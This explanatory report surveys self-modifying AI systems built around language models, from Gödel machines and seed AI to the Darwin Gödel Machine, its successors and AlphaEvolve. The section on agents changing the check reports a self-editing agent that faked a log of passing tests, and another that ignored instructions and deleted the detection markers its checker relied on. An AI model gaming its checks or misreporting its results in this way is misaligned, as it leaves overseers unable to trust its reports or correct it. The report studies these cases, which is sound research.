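# Joining self-modifying systems to language models: who might build them, and when

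## What it means to join a self-modifying system to a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict what text comes next. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so the company that sells the model serves its customers one fixed version until it releases another. Companies do this because training costs far more than answering a question, and because they want customers to use the version they tested.

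A self-modifying system can change its own code, weights or learning procedure. In a hybrid of such a system and a language model, some mechanism alters the software around the model, how the model trains, or its weights, then tests the result and keeps the changes that score better.

The software around the model is called the scaffold or harness. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) include in it the standing instructions, the tools, the memory, the code that coordinates the work and the rules for when to stop. By their definition, a model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory instead of answering once and halting. A coding assistant that opens files, runs tests and tries again after a failure is a language model plus a scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary text and code, so both people and the model running inside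 it can read and edit it.

### From Good to seed AI

The idea predates language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", and guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The argument requires each machine to be able to design a better one, which fails if better designs become harder to find faster than the designers improve. It doesn't require a program that edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the feedback can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers.

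The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned self-rewriting into an exact design. The program that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the outside world by any ordinary method, while the other searches for proofs. The program carries axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

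u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r is the reward at each step, t the present moment, T the end of the machine's lifetime, s the machine's current state and Env the state of the environment. The machine searches through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs. A rewrite takes effect only if its paired proof shows that making the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program alone. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

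A proof that switching now is better than leaving the program alone already takes later rewrites into account, because leaving the program alone includes the option of searching on and finding a better rewrite. Schmidhuber could therefore show that, relative to its axioms and resources, the machine never accepts a small gain that blocks a larger one. But it must reject every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even unlimited computing power would not remove this restriction. A real machine would also have to reject any improvement it could not prove in the time and memory it had.

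Some rewrites would pass the proof requirement, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes very little time relative to the machine's lifetime. Most changes people want to make to an AI system are harder to prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent, such as a program that runs tests. The tool may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the underlying model's training and the task. Programmers make such changes without waiting for a proof and see what happens. This weakens Schmidhuber's reply to the complaint that theorem proving is hard, which was that people face the same limits when a proof is hard to find. A stronger theorem prover would remove only part of the difficulty, because nobody has axioms that describe how a large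 trained network will behave on open-ended work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, took an approach that did not rely on proofs. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Yudkowsky conceded that such a system can help to build itself only once it has some intelligence, and called self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". Many present hybrids roughly match what Yudkowsky expected of a young seed AI, which would work on small parts of itself, against clear measures of performance supplied by its programmers, while people did nearly all the important work.

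Yudkowsky also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture is an example of the weak kind. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains acquiring it stay much the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains improve the intelligence that produces them.

### What the language model supplies

Testing a change instead of proving its worth was also an old idea. Schmidhuber's earlier learning programs undid self-modifications that were not followed by faster gains in reward, and Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early decades of AI, revised its own rules of thumb. Such systems lacked a rich supply of changes worth testing. A random edit to a program usually breaks it, and a fixed list of hand-written improvements runs out, as it does for a compiler that tidies code in a set number of ways.

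A language model that has learned from large amounts of code can propose the kind of edit a programmer might make, run it, read the error message and try again. Many of its proposals are wrong, but enough of them work that testing can find useful ones. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version of the Gödel machine could not be built until capable language-model agents arrived. The same paper cites Evolution through Large Models, a project that used code-trained models as "intelligent mutation operators". The phrase comes from evolutionary search, which makes variants of a program, scores them and makes new variants from those it keeps. The language model generates the variants, which used to be generated at random.

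Broadly, the language model in such a hybrid receives the current program and a record of where it failed, proposes a change, and writes the code for it. The modified program then attempts a set of tasks, and an evaluator scores the attempts. If the program does well enough, it joins the pool of versions from which later rounds start. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named partly after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, uses tests like these instead of proofs.

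A proof in Schmidhuber's scheme covers all the later consequences of a change, provided the axioms are right, whereas a test covers only the tasks it includes. A system that relies on tests therefore depends heavily on its evaluator. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's own opinion of its work, and find that self-improvement has been strongest where the check was strongest. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one.

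### Where the mechanism attaches

Self-modification can act on the scaffold, on the training process or on the weights.

The scaffold is the easiest part to change. Live-SWE-Agent, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), fixes software bugs and changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, as it works. If such an agent kept searching a large project for the same sort of information, it could write a search script and reuse it. The model's weights don't change, and someone can read the script and delete it if it turns out to be useless.

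A mechanism that works on the training process changes the code and methods that produce a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small test of this kind that the company runs with each Claude release. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing models on the same task is more informative. Because the code trains a separate, small model, Claude benefits only if Anthropic applies such improvements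 when training a later Claude.

Changing the weights means changing the trained model itself. In a simple version, a model attempts many mathematics problems, a checker discards the wrong answers, and a training run adjusts the weights using the remaining answers. The next round starts from the adjusted model. Chen and colleagues note that such gains persist in the weights but are limited by the quality of the signal used to select the training data. A variant called test-time training adjusts the weights during use, for a single question or session. Mistakes are harder to trace in weights than in a scaffold, because no one can read a changed weight the way a programmer reads a changed line of code.

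Who can join a self-modifying system to a language model depends largely on which part the system modifies. To build one that rewrites its scaffold, a small team needs access to somebody else's model and a good set of tests. To build one that rewrites training or weights, the team needs a model it is allowed to alter and the computing power to train it, which is very expensive at the scale of the leading models. Zhang and colleagues thought their method could extend to an agent that rewrites its own training scripts, but left this for future work because of the computation it would take.

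### One term with several meanings

The stronger possibility is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which each gain also makes the system better at producing the next. Kaitlyn Huamani and Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), reported that some leading companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told them that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which counts as RSI under the looser definition.

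Anthropic defines RSI strictly, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says this has not happened and is not inevitable. OpenAI treats RSI more as a matter of degree. It had seen "early signs" of RSI in its systems by the time *RSI Is the New AGI*, an overview of the debate, appeared, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) distinguishes "progress toward RSI" from "full RSI". In a job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, OpenAI says its RSI team builds systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also defines RSI broadly, as a process in which AI helps with its own research and development, the better AI that results helps more, and so on. "Self" there refers only to the circular structure of the process.

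So one company can announce signs of RSI while another, with comparable systems, reports that RSI has not arrived, and both can be right.

### Four milestones

Dates for "self-improving AI" are hard to compare until it is clear which event they refer to. Four are in circulation.

The most modest kind is a hybrid that improves itself on a narrow task, such as a coding agent that rewrites its scaffold and then scores higher on a coding test. Researchers have done this many times. In nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, improvement is bounded in this way, with a system improving against a fixed outside measure. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) explains that this does not amount to recursive self-improvement because agents can make training cheaper or code faster without making the research process behind those gains more efficient.

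A larger step is AI that does most of the steps of research under human direction. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. In the same month, according to ABC News, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, where "leading" meant completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under supervision. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions and need less human input. But OpenAI says this researcher would also work under human supervision, so it has not promised AI that builds its successor alone by that date.

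Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as AI building its successor without people. Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and Anthropic finds that it mainly lacks judgement about which goals to pursue. A system could design and train the next model with nobody directing it and still depend on human-run chip factories, power stations and budgets, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks that any claim about AI working "without people" specify how much human involvement remains, and where.

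Improvement can also speed itself up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold where a gain in AI research ability adds enough to later research to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. This threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. If a new model makes a laboratory 20% more productive, but the next gain of the same size takes 30% more work because the easy ideas have been used up, that gain will take about 8% longer than the last one. If the model instead makes the laboratory 30% more productive and the next gain takes 20% more work, that gain will take about 8% less time.

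Autonomy and acceleration can therefore occur separately. An AI system might run the whole cycle unattended and still take longer over each new generation, while a laboratory where people direct every project might speed up. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that research gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much more quickly than people. That is a good reason to expect a jump in speed when machines take over a task, but progress could still slow afterwards. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the end of September, concluded that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that studies had not yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

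## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's scaffold is software, so a coding agent that can repair other programs can also try to repair its own scaffold. Several research groups have built agents that do this repeatedly, and the best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025. In all the systems below, the language model's weights stay fixed and only the instructions, tools and code around it change, so any improvement comes from making better use of the same model.

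A higher test score could mean that the agent has become a better programmer, and therefore better at editing itself, or only that its scaffold now suits that particular test.

### Before the Darwin Gödel Machine

Early self-modifying programs relied on people to judge their changes. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the success of Lenat's EURISKO depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. A coding agent can use automated tests for much of that judgement.

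*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) credits two projects from 2024 with the first experiments on language-model agents that modify their own scaffolds. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, one agent produces other agents. Its score is the quality of the agents it produces, and that score guides changes to it. Gödel Agent, by Xunjian Yin and colleagues, combines the two roles in a single system that solves tasks and rewrites itself.

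Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, saw a weakness in both. The tasks did not always require the abilities that self-modification needs, so a system might score better without getting better at improving itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Maxime Robeyns and colleagues published in 2025 at about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, avoids much of this problem because solving its coding tasks and editing its own code both require coding skill. But SICA always builds on its best version so far, so it can get stuck when no single change raises the score, even if two or three changes together would.

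### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of every working version of itself. The archive begins with one deliberately simple agent, which in the main experiment was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files.

Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. The program gives every agent a weight w:

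w = s × h, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of test tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. High scorers are therefore selected most often early on, but agents without children still have a chance of being selected.

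A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent agent's failures. It reads the agent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them at the time. o1 also saw the hidden tests for the failed task, so its requests could have leaked answers, but the team read through logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

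The parent then carries out the request on its own code, producing a child. The child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check whether it can still edit a program. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On the main benchmark, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since 60 tasks on that benchmark cost about $350.

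Any child agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the main run, the eventual winner descended from agents that scored below their parents at rounds 4 and 56. A program that kept only improvements would have discarded those agents.

### What 80 rounds produced

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, which the agent has to fix by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

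Most of the changes were ordinary software engineering. The editor could now show a chosen range of lines and replace one piece of text without touching the rest of the file. The workflow now included several attempts at each task, a record of earlier failures, and a second call to a model to pick the best attempt. The final agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench, but worse than the best closed ones.

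The comparisons with stripped-down versions are better evidence about the mechanism than the headline scores are. The Polyglot figures here differ from those for the full set because they come from the 50-task sample used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
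| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system barely improved. When the starting agent made every edit, so that the agent doing the editing never changed, SWE-bench performance still rose by 19 of the 30 percentage points. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary search, in which a fixed programmer tries many changes and keeps a record of them, and self-modification added the other 11 points.

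A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed improver cost about $10,000, so some of the 11-point gap could come from the extra spending. But the fixed version improved early and then levelled off, so more money might not have helped it much. The result seems fairly repeatable on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

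SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) recounts that OpenAI reached this conclusion in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws affect the comparisons in the table less than the absolute scores. All the versions used the same model, which had seen the same problems, so the differences between them still reflect the scaffold. A score of 50% is weak evidence of how the agent would cope with unfamiliar software.

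### When the agent changes the check

The DGM also produced false successes. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, the start-up that built the system with university researchers, describes an agent that wrote what looked like the log of a successful test run when no test had run. The log became part of the model's input, and the agent carried on as if its code had passed.

The team tried to use the DGM to fix this. They inserted special markers whenever a tool ran, and a checker searched for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only mean that the model was imitating a tool. Agents earned up to 2 points for avoiding invented tool use. One descendant scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as removing invented output from the model's text. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had ignored explicit instructions and deleted the code that inserted the markers,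 so the checker could no longer detect invented tool use.

The researchers caught the deletion because the archive records every change. They had also hidden the checking code from the agent, and they report that such gaming was more frequent when the agent could see that code. The highest-scoring agent in the experiment had not solved the problem, and a system that selects agents by score alone would have built on it. The deletion involved only a few lines of code and was easy to spot, but similar changes may be harder to find in larger programs with many more edits.

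### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM assumes that an agent with a better coding score will produce better children. Wang and colleagues, a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia that includes Schmidhuber, tested this assumption and found only weak support for it. They measured, in finished search trees, how well an agent's score predicted the best result among its later descendants. On a 60-task SWE-bench sample, the correlation was 0.29 for the DGM's measure and 0.44 for SICA's, where 1 is perfect prediction. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.27.

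Their Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, therefore rates an agent by its whole family. Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade, and the quantity HGM aims at is "clade-metaproductivity", or CMP:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over all a′ in C(a) ]

C(a) is the clade of agent a at the end of the search, U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E is the expected value. CMP is thus the score that one should expect from the best agent in the family once the budget has run out. Nobody can know this in advance, so HGM estimates it from the results so far:

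estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes in the clade + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 20 and 22 of 60. Pooling the three results gives A an estimate of 72/180, or 40%. Agent B passes only 24 of 60, but its children pass 33 and 36, so its estimate is 93/180, or about 52%. The DGM's score term would favour A, while HGM would favour B.

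HGM chooses which agent to build on partly at random. For each agent, it draws a random success rate that is plausible given the family's passes and failures, then picks the agent with the highest draw rather than the highest estimate. Draws vary more for families with few results, so HGM sometimes picks agents from these families and gathers more results on them. HGM also separates testing agents from creating them. It can stop testing a new agent after a few tasks if it does badly, and it creates another only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

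A theorem shows that a system that knew the true CMP of every agent could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine about which changes to accept. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. It gives a reason to aim at CMP, but it does not show that an estimate from a few hundred tests is close enough to the true value.

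The estimate predicted descendants' performance better than plain scores, with correlations of 0.78 on the SWE-bench sample and 0.63 on Polyglot. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, HGM's lead over SICA on SWE-bench shrinks, with correlations of 0.51 for HGM and 0.44 for SICA.

The gain in final performance was smaller. With OpenAI's GPT-5 making the edits and GPT-5 mini solving the tasks, all three systems started at 40.0% on the SWE-bench sample. After 800 tests, HGM had reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, though SICA had run into repeated errors before it was halfway through. The sample had 60 tasks, so HGM solved two more than the DGM. HGM's saving in computation is more convincing. It used 517 processor-hours on the SWE-bench sample, compared with the DGM's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385.

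In a larger run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used. The improved agent solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the improved agent.

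### Editing the improver as well

In the DGM, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a request for improvement, and the agent cannot change it. The procedure is also specific to coding. An agent that gets better at fixing software probably also gets better at editing itself, which is probably not true of one that gets better at writing poetry.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is one editable program with two parts. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent reads earlier versions and their results and rewrites the program, including its own code. The system keeps the DGM's archive. In the main experiments, people still set the rules for choosing parents and scoring children, and the language model stayed frozen.

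On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, although nobody had tailored them to coding. Their score on the full set rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The difference was large on other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected an AI paper. Over five runs of 100 rounds, hyperagents reached a median accuracy of 71% on that task, while the unmodified DGM had a median of zero. A human-designed reviewing agent scored 63%.

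The starting agent had also scored zero, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 71% came from learning to format answers correctly. After the researchers rewrote the DGM's procedure by hand for the new task, it scored 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' score. The experiment therefore shows that a program can replace this manual tailoring, but does not clearly show that it tailors better than people do.

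The other task was to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The system practised on walking forward and was then tested on a new goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the hand-tailored DGM often wrote rewards that only taught it to stand tall. Hyperagents' scores rose from 0.060 to 0.372, and the tailored DGM reached 0.348.

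When the researchers froze the meta agent in its original state, the paper-review score stayed at zero and the robot score reached only 0.213. This is a stronger effect than the corresponding test showed for the DGM, and it suggests that the changes to the meta agent mattered. The code shows that these changes included a lasting memory and a way to track performance across versions, which the meta agents had added without being told to.

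### Comparing lineages

The DGM and HGM base each edit on one agent's failure on one task, so they can easily treat a chance failure as a real fault. The archive holds thousands of other results that could help with the diagnosis, but these systems use them only to decide which agent to edit or test next.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) applies those results. Its system, MGM, keeps HGM's method of choosing agents and adds two kinds of edit. In "reaction-norm mutation", an agent compares its own behaviour on two tasks and looks for a weakness common to both. In "cross-lineage hybridization", an agent that failed a task studies how an agent from another branch handled it. The failing agent has to work out what the other did better and build its own version, rather than copy the other's code.

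A simple model explains why this could help. Suppose a perfect scaffold needs L features, d of them are currently wrong, and each task depends on k of them. The chance of solving a task is then

P = ((L − d) / L)^k

An agent with 100 features, 20 of them wrong, solves about 33% of tasks that each need five features. If it repairs ten of the faults, it solves about 59%. From one failure, the agent can learn only that at least one of the five features is wrong. If a second task fails for the same reason, the fault must be among the fewer features that both tasks need. Liu and colleagues prove that comparing failures raises the chance of a correct repair under these conditions. But the proof assumes that the comparison is sound, and in their simulations the advantage disappeared when comparisons provided no extra information. Experiments are needed to show whether real agents make sound comparisons.

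The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, with 200 tests per run. On the 60-task SWE-bench sample, MGM raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, while HGM reached 73.3%. On the Polyglot sample, MGM raised it from 50.8% to 93.2%, while HGM reached 77.9%. MGM and HGM took about the same time.

Removing reaction-norm mutation cut MGM's Polyglot score to 79.7%, and removing cross-lineage hybridization cut it to 74.6%. The second score is lower than HGM's, even though the reduced system still had one more kind of edit than HGM, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments were too expensive for them to repeat the search many times.

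### Improving without test scores

In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues asked in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* whether the tests are necessary. In their system, ELITE, the agent reads its own code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent, then inspects the seven programs to see which changes complement each other, overlap or conflict. It then writes a single child that combines the compatible changes. In one case, the child combined one program's ability to read all of a command's output with another's ability to report whether the command had failed.

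ELITE checks only that a child agent's program runs, keeps its required interfaces and can call its tools. If the child fails, ELITE keeps the parent. It has no information about how well any of these agents solves a task. Without the checks, average performance across three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

The main comparison used the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of work on large programs. ELITE's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, the DGM's to 86.7% and HGM's to 88.3%. ELITE took about 5 hours and $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the DGM and 16 hours and $30 for HGM.

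The fall in price means a student could pay for such an experiment. In 2025, 60 attempts at SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. By late 2026, a whole DGM run cost $45, with a cheaper model and 810 attempts at tasks from a different benchmark.

ELITE's success also shows how much knowledge of good scaffolds a modern language model already contains. With no information about results, the model could identify what was missing from an agent's code and add it. Some of what earlier systems seemed to discover through evolution may have been knowledge that the model would have supplied anyway.

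### Better at improving, or better at the test?

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a robotics paper, defines improvement using J, a system's performance on a common test. A system acts better if its new version L′ beats its old version L, or J(L′) > J(L). To find out whether an improvement procedure has got better, researchers have to start the old procedure P and the new one P′ from the same learner L₀, with the same resources, and check whether J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)). Recursion also requires the improved procedure to go on to improve itself. Nearly all the scores above show only whether L′ beats L.

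An agent's gains from rewriting its own code may not carry over to other tests or models. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found some signs that they do. An agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, while the starting agent scored 14.2%. When both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of their original model, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the starting agent scored 19.0%. But an agent that had evolved on Polyglot beat the starting agent by only about one point on that test when both used other models, with 33.3% against 32.0% on one model and 36.8% against 35.6% on another.

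Ren and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with newer models. This time the DGM and HGM evolved on SWE-bench Pro, and all the agents then attempted the two other benchmarks without further changes.

| Agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
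| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The DGM gained almost 27 points on the benchmark it had practised on and lost about a point on each of the others. HGM gained 28 points there and about one point elsewhere. These are averages of three runs, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the weak results on the other benchmarks. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the DGM gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and nothing on Polyglot, while HGM gained 6 and 8 points respectively.

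The stronger model inside the agent may be one reason for the change since 2025. The starting scaffold was still the DGM's simple one, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it solved 64% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, compared with 20% or less in 2025. A model that performs well with crude tools gains less from better ones, so more of the remaining gains may come from behavior that suits one benchmark.

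Transfer also depends on the method. Liu and colleagues took agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them on SWE-bench Pro. The score fell from 16.7% to 13.3% for HGM's agent and rose to 26.7% for MGM's. Comparing failures across tasks and lineages may direct the edits towards general faults. ELITE, which had no test to fit itself to, transferred best in the table above.

A scaffold can also raise a score without extending what the model can do. If a model solves a problem one time in four, a scaffold that makes several attempts and picks the best will often solve it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes this gain in reliability from success on tasks the system previously couldn't do, and notes that early gains sometimes reverse.

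There is some evidence that the improvement procedure itself gets better. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. Together with the 11-point difference in final scores, this suggests that the later agents had become better at working on their own code.

Zhang and colleagues tested the point more directly in the hyperagents experiments. They froze the improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics, then gave each one 50 attempts to build a better agent for the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Improvers from the hand-tailored DGM produced about zero gain, as did the starting improver. Improvers from the hyperagents runs produced a large gain, little of which came from the task agents transferred with them. This is the best evidence so far that one of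 these systems has learned something general about how to improve agents. Its main weakness is that the starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so some of the gain may reflect skill at fixing formats.

None of this amounts to acceleration. In one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added 5 points, with two setbacks along the way. Scores near the top of a test leave little room for gains, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the improver had weakened. But shrinking gains are typical of an optimisation that uses up its easy improvements.

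To show acceleration, researchers would need to give improvers from several successive generations the same starting agent and budget, and find that each generation produces larger gains on unseen tasks than the last. The hyperagents experiments come closest, because changes from one run kept accumulating in a later run on another task, but Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Wu and colleagues concluded the same about the whole field in their September survey, and named the quality of feedback, interactions between successive changes and the lack of independent validation as the main constraints.

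The frozen model limits these systems too. Zhang and colleagues expected the underlying model's abilities to limit what the DGM could achieve as long as it could not change how that model was trained.

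## Systems that rewrite the model's training, weights or architecture

A better scaffold helps a model use the abilities it already has. A hybrid has to change the model's training, weights or architecture (the arrangement of parts that turns input into output) to give it new ones. These changes are harder to test than a new tool or prompt, because testing them usually requires training at least part of a model.

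### Faster code for training the next model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves a program supplied by the user, who also provides a description of the problem and an evaluator that scores any candidate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model changes some of the better programs found so far. AlphaEvolve then compiles, scores and ranks the new versions, and adds only the best correct ones to the database it uses to start the next round. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the ranking also depends on features such as length and complexity, which keeps some variety in the database.

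Google has applied AlphaEvolve to the software behind its own models. At the launch, VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reported that it was already used in Google's data centres, chip designs and AI training. AlphaEvolve improved job scheduling, which recovered about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, according to AI Tech Connect's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It also found a better way to split up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models. *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* reports that the multiplications ran 23% faster on average than with the method experts had designed, and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

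Gemini models proposed code that now helps train Gemini models, but this loop is weak because the code made training only 1% shorter. AlphaEvolve made the multiplications 23% faster, which cut their running time by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23). They must therefore have taken up about 5% of training time, so even making them instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%. Larger gains have to come from other parts of the process.

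The saving also does little to produce the next one. If the first round saved 1%, the second would save only 1.01%, even if Google used the whole saving for further searching, results grew in proportion to computing power, and easy ideas didn't run short. AlphaEvolve itself benefits only once Google uses the saved time to build a better model and puts that model inside AlphaEvolve.

People also do much of the work around the loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-on-the-loop" for systems in which scoring is automatic but people audit the results and decide what to deploy.

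Google has since widened AlphaEvolve's use. By May 2026 it had improved circuits for the next generation of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, according to daily.dev's *AlphaEvolve*. The payments company Klarna had used it to double the speed at which it trained one of its models. That gain is far larger than Gemini's 1%, perhaps because Google's engineers had already tuned their code heavily. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), of Google Cloud, announced a private preview for customers in December 2025, and general release followed in July 2026. Other groups have reimplemented the method. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

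AlphaEvolve's language model keeps the same weights throughout a search. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, argue that this may hold back long-run progress, because good programs need increasingly precise changes. They point to ThetaEvolve, a later system that uses reinforcement learning to update the proposing model's weights after each batch of candidates. This makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, so it can get better at proposing candidates while the search runs, though people still chose how it learns.

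### A model that writes its own training data

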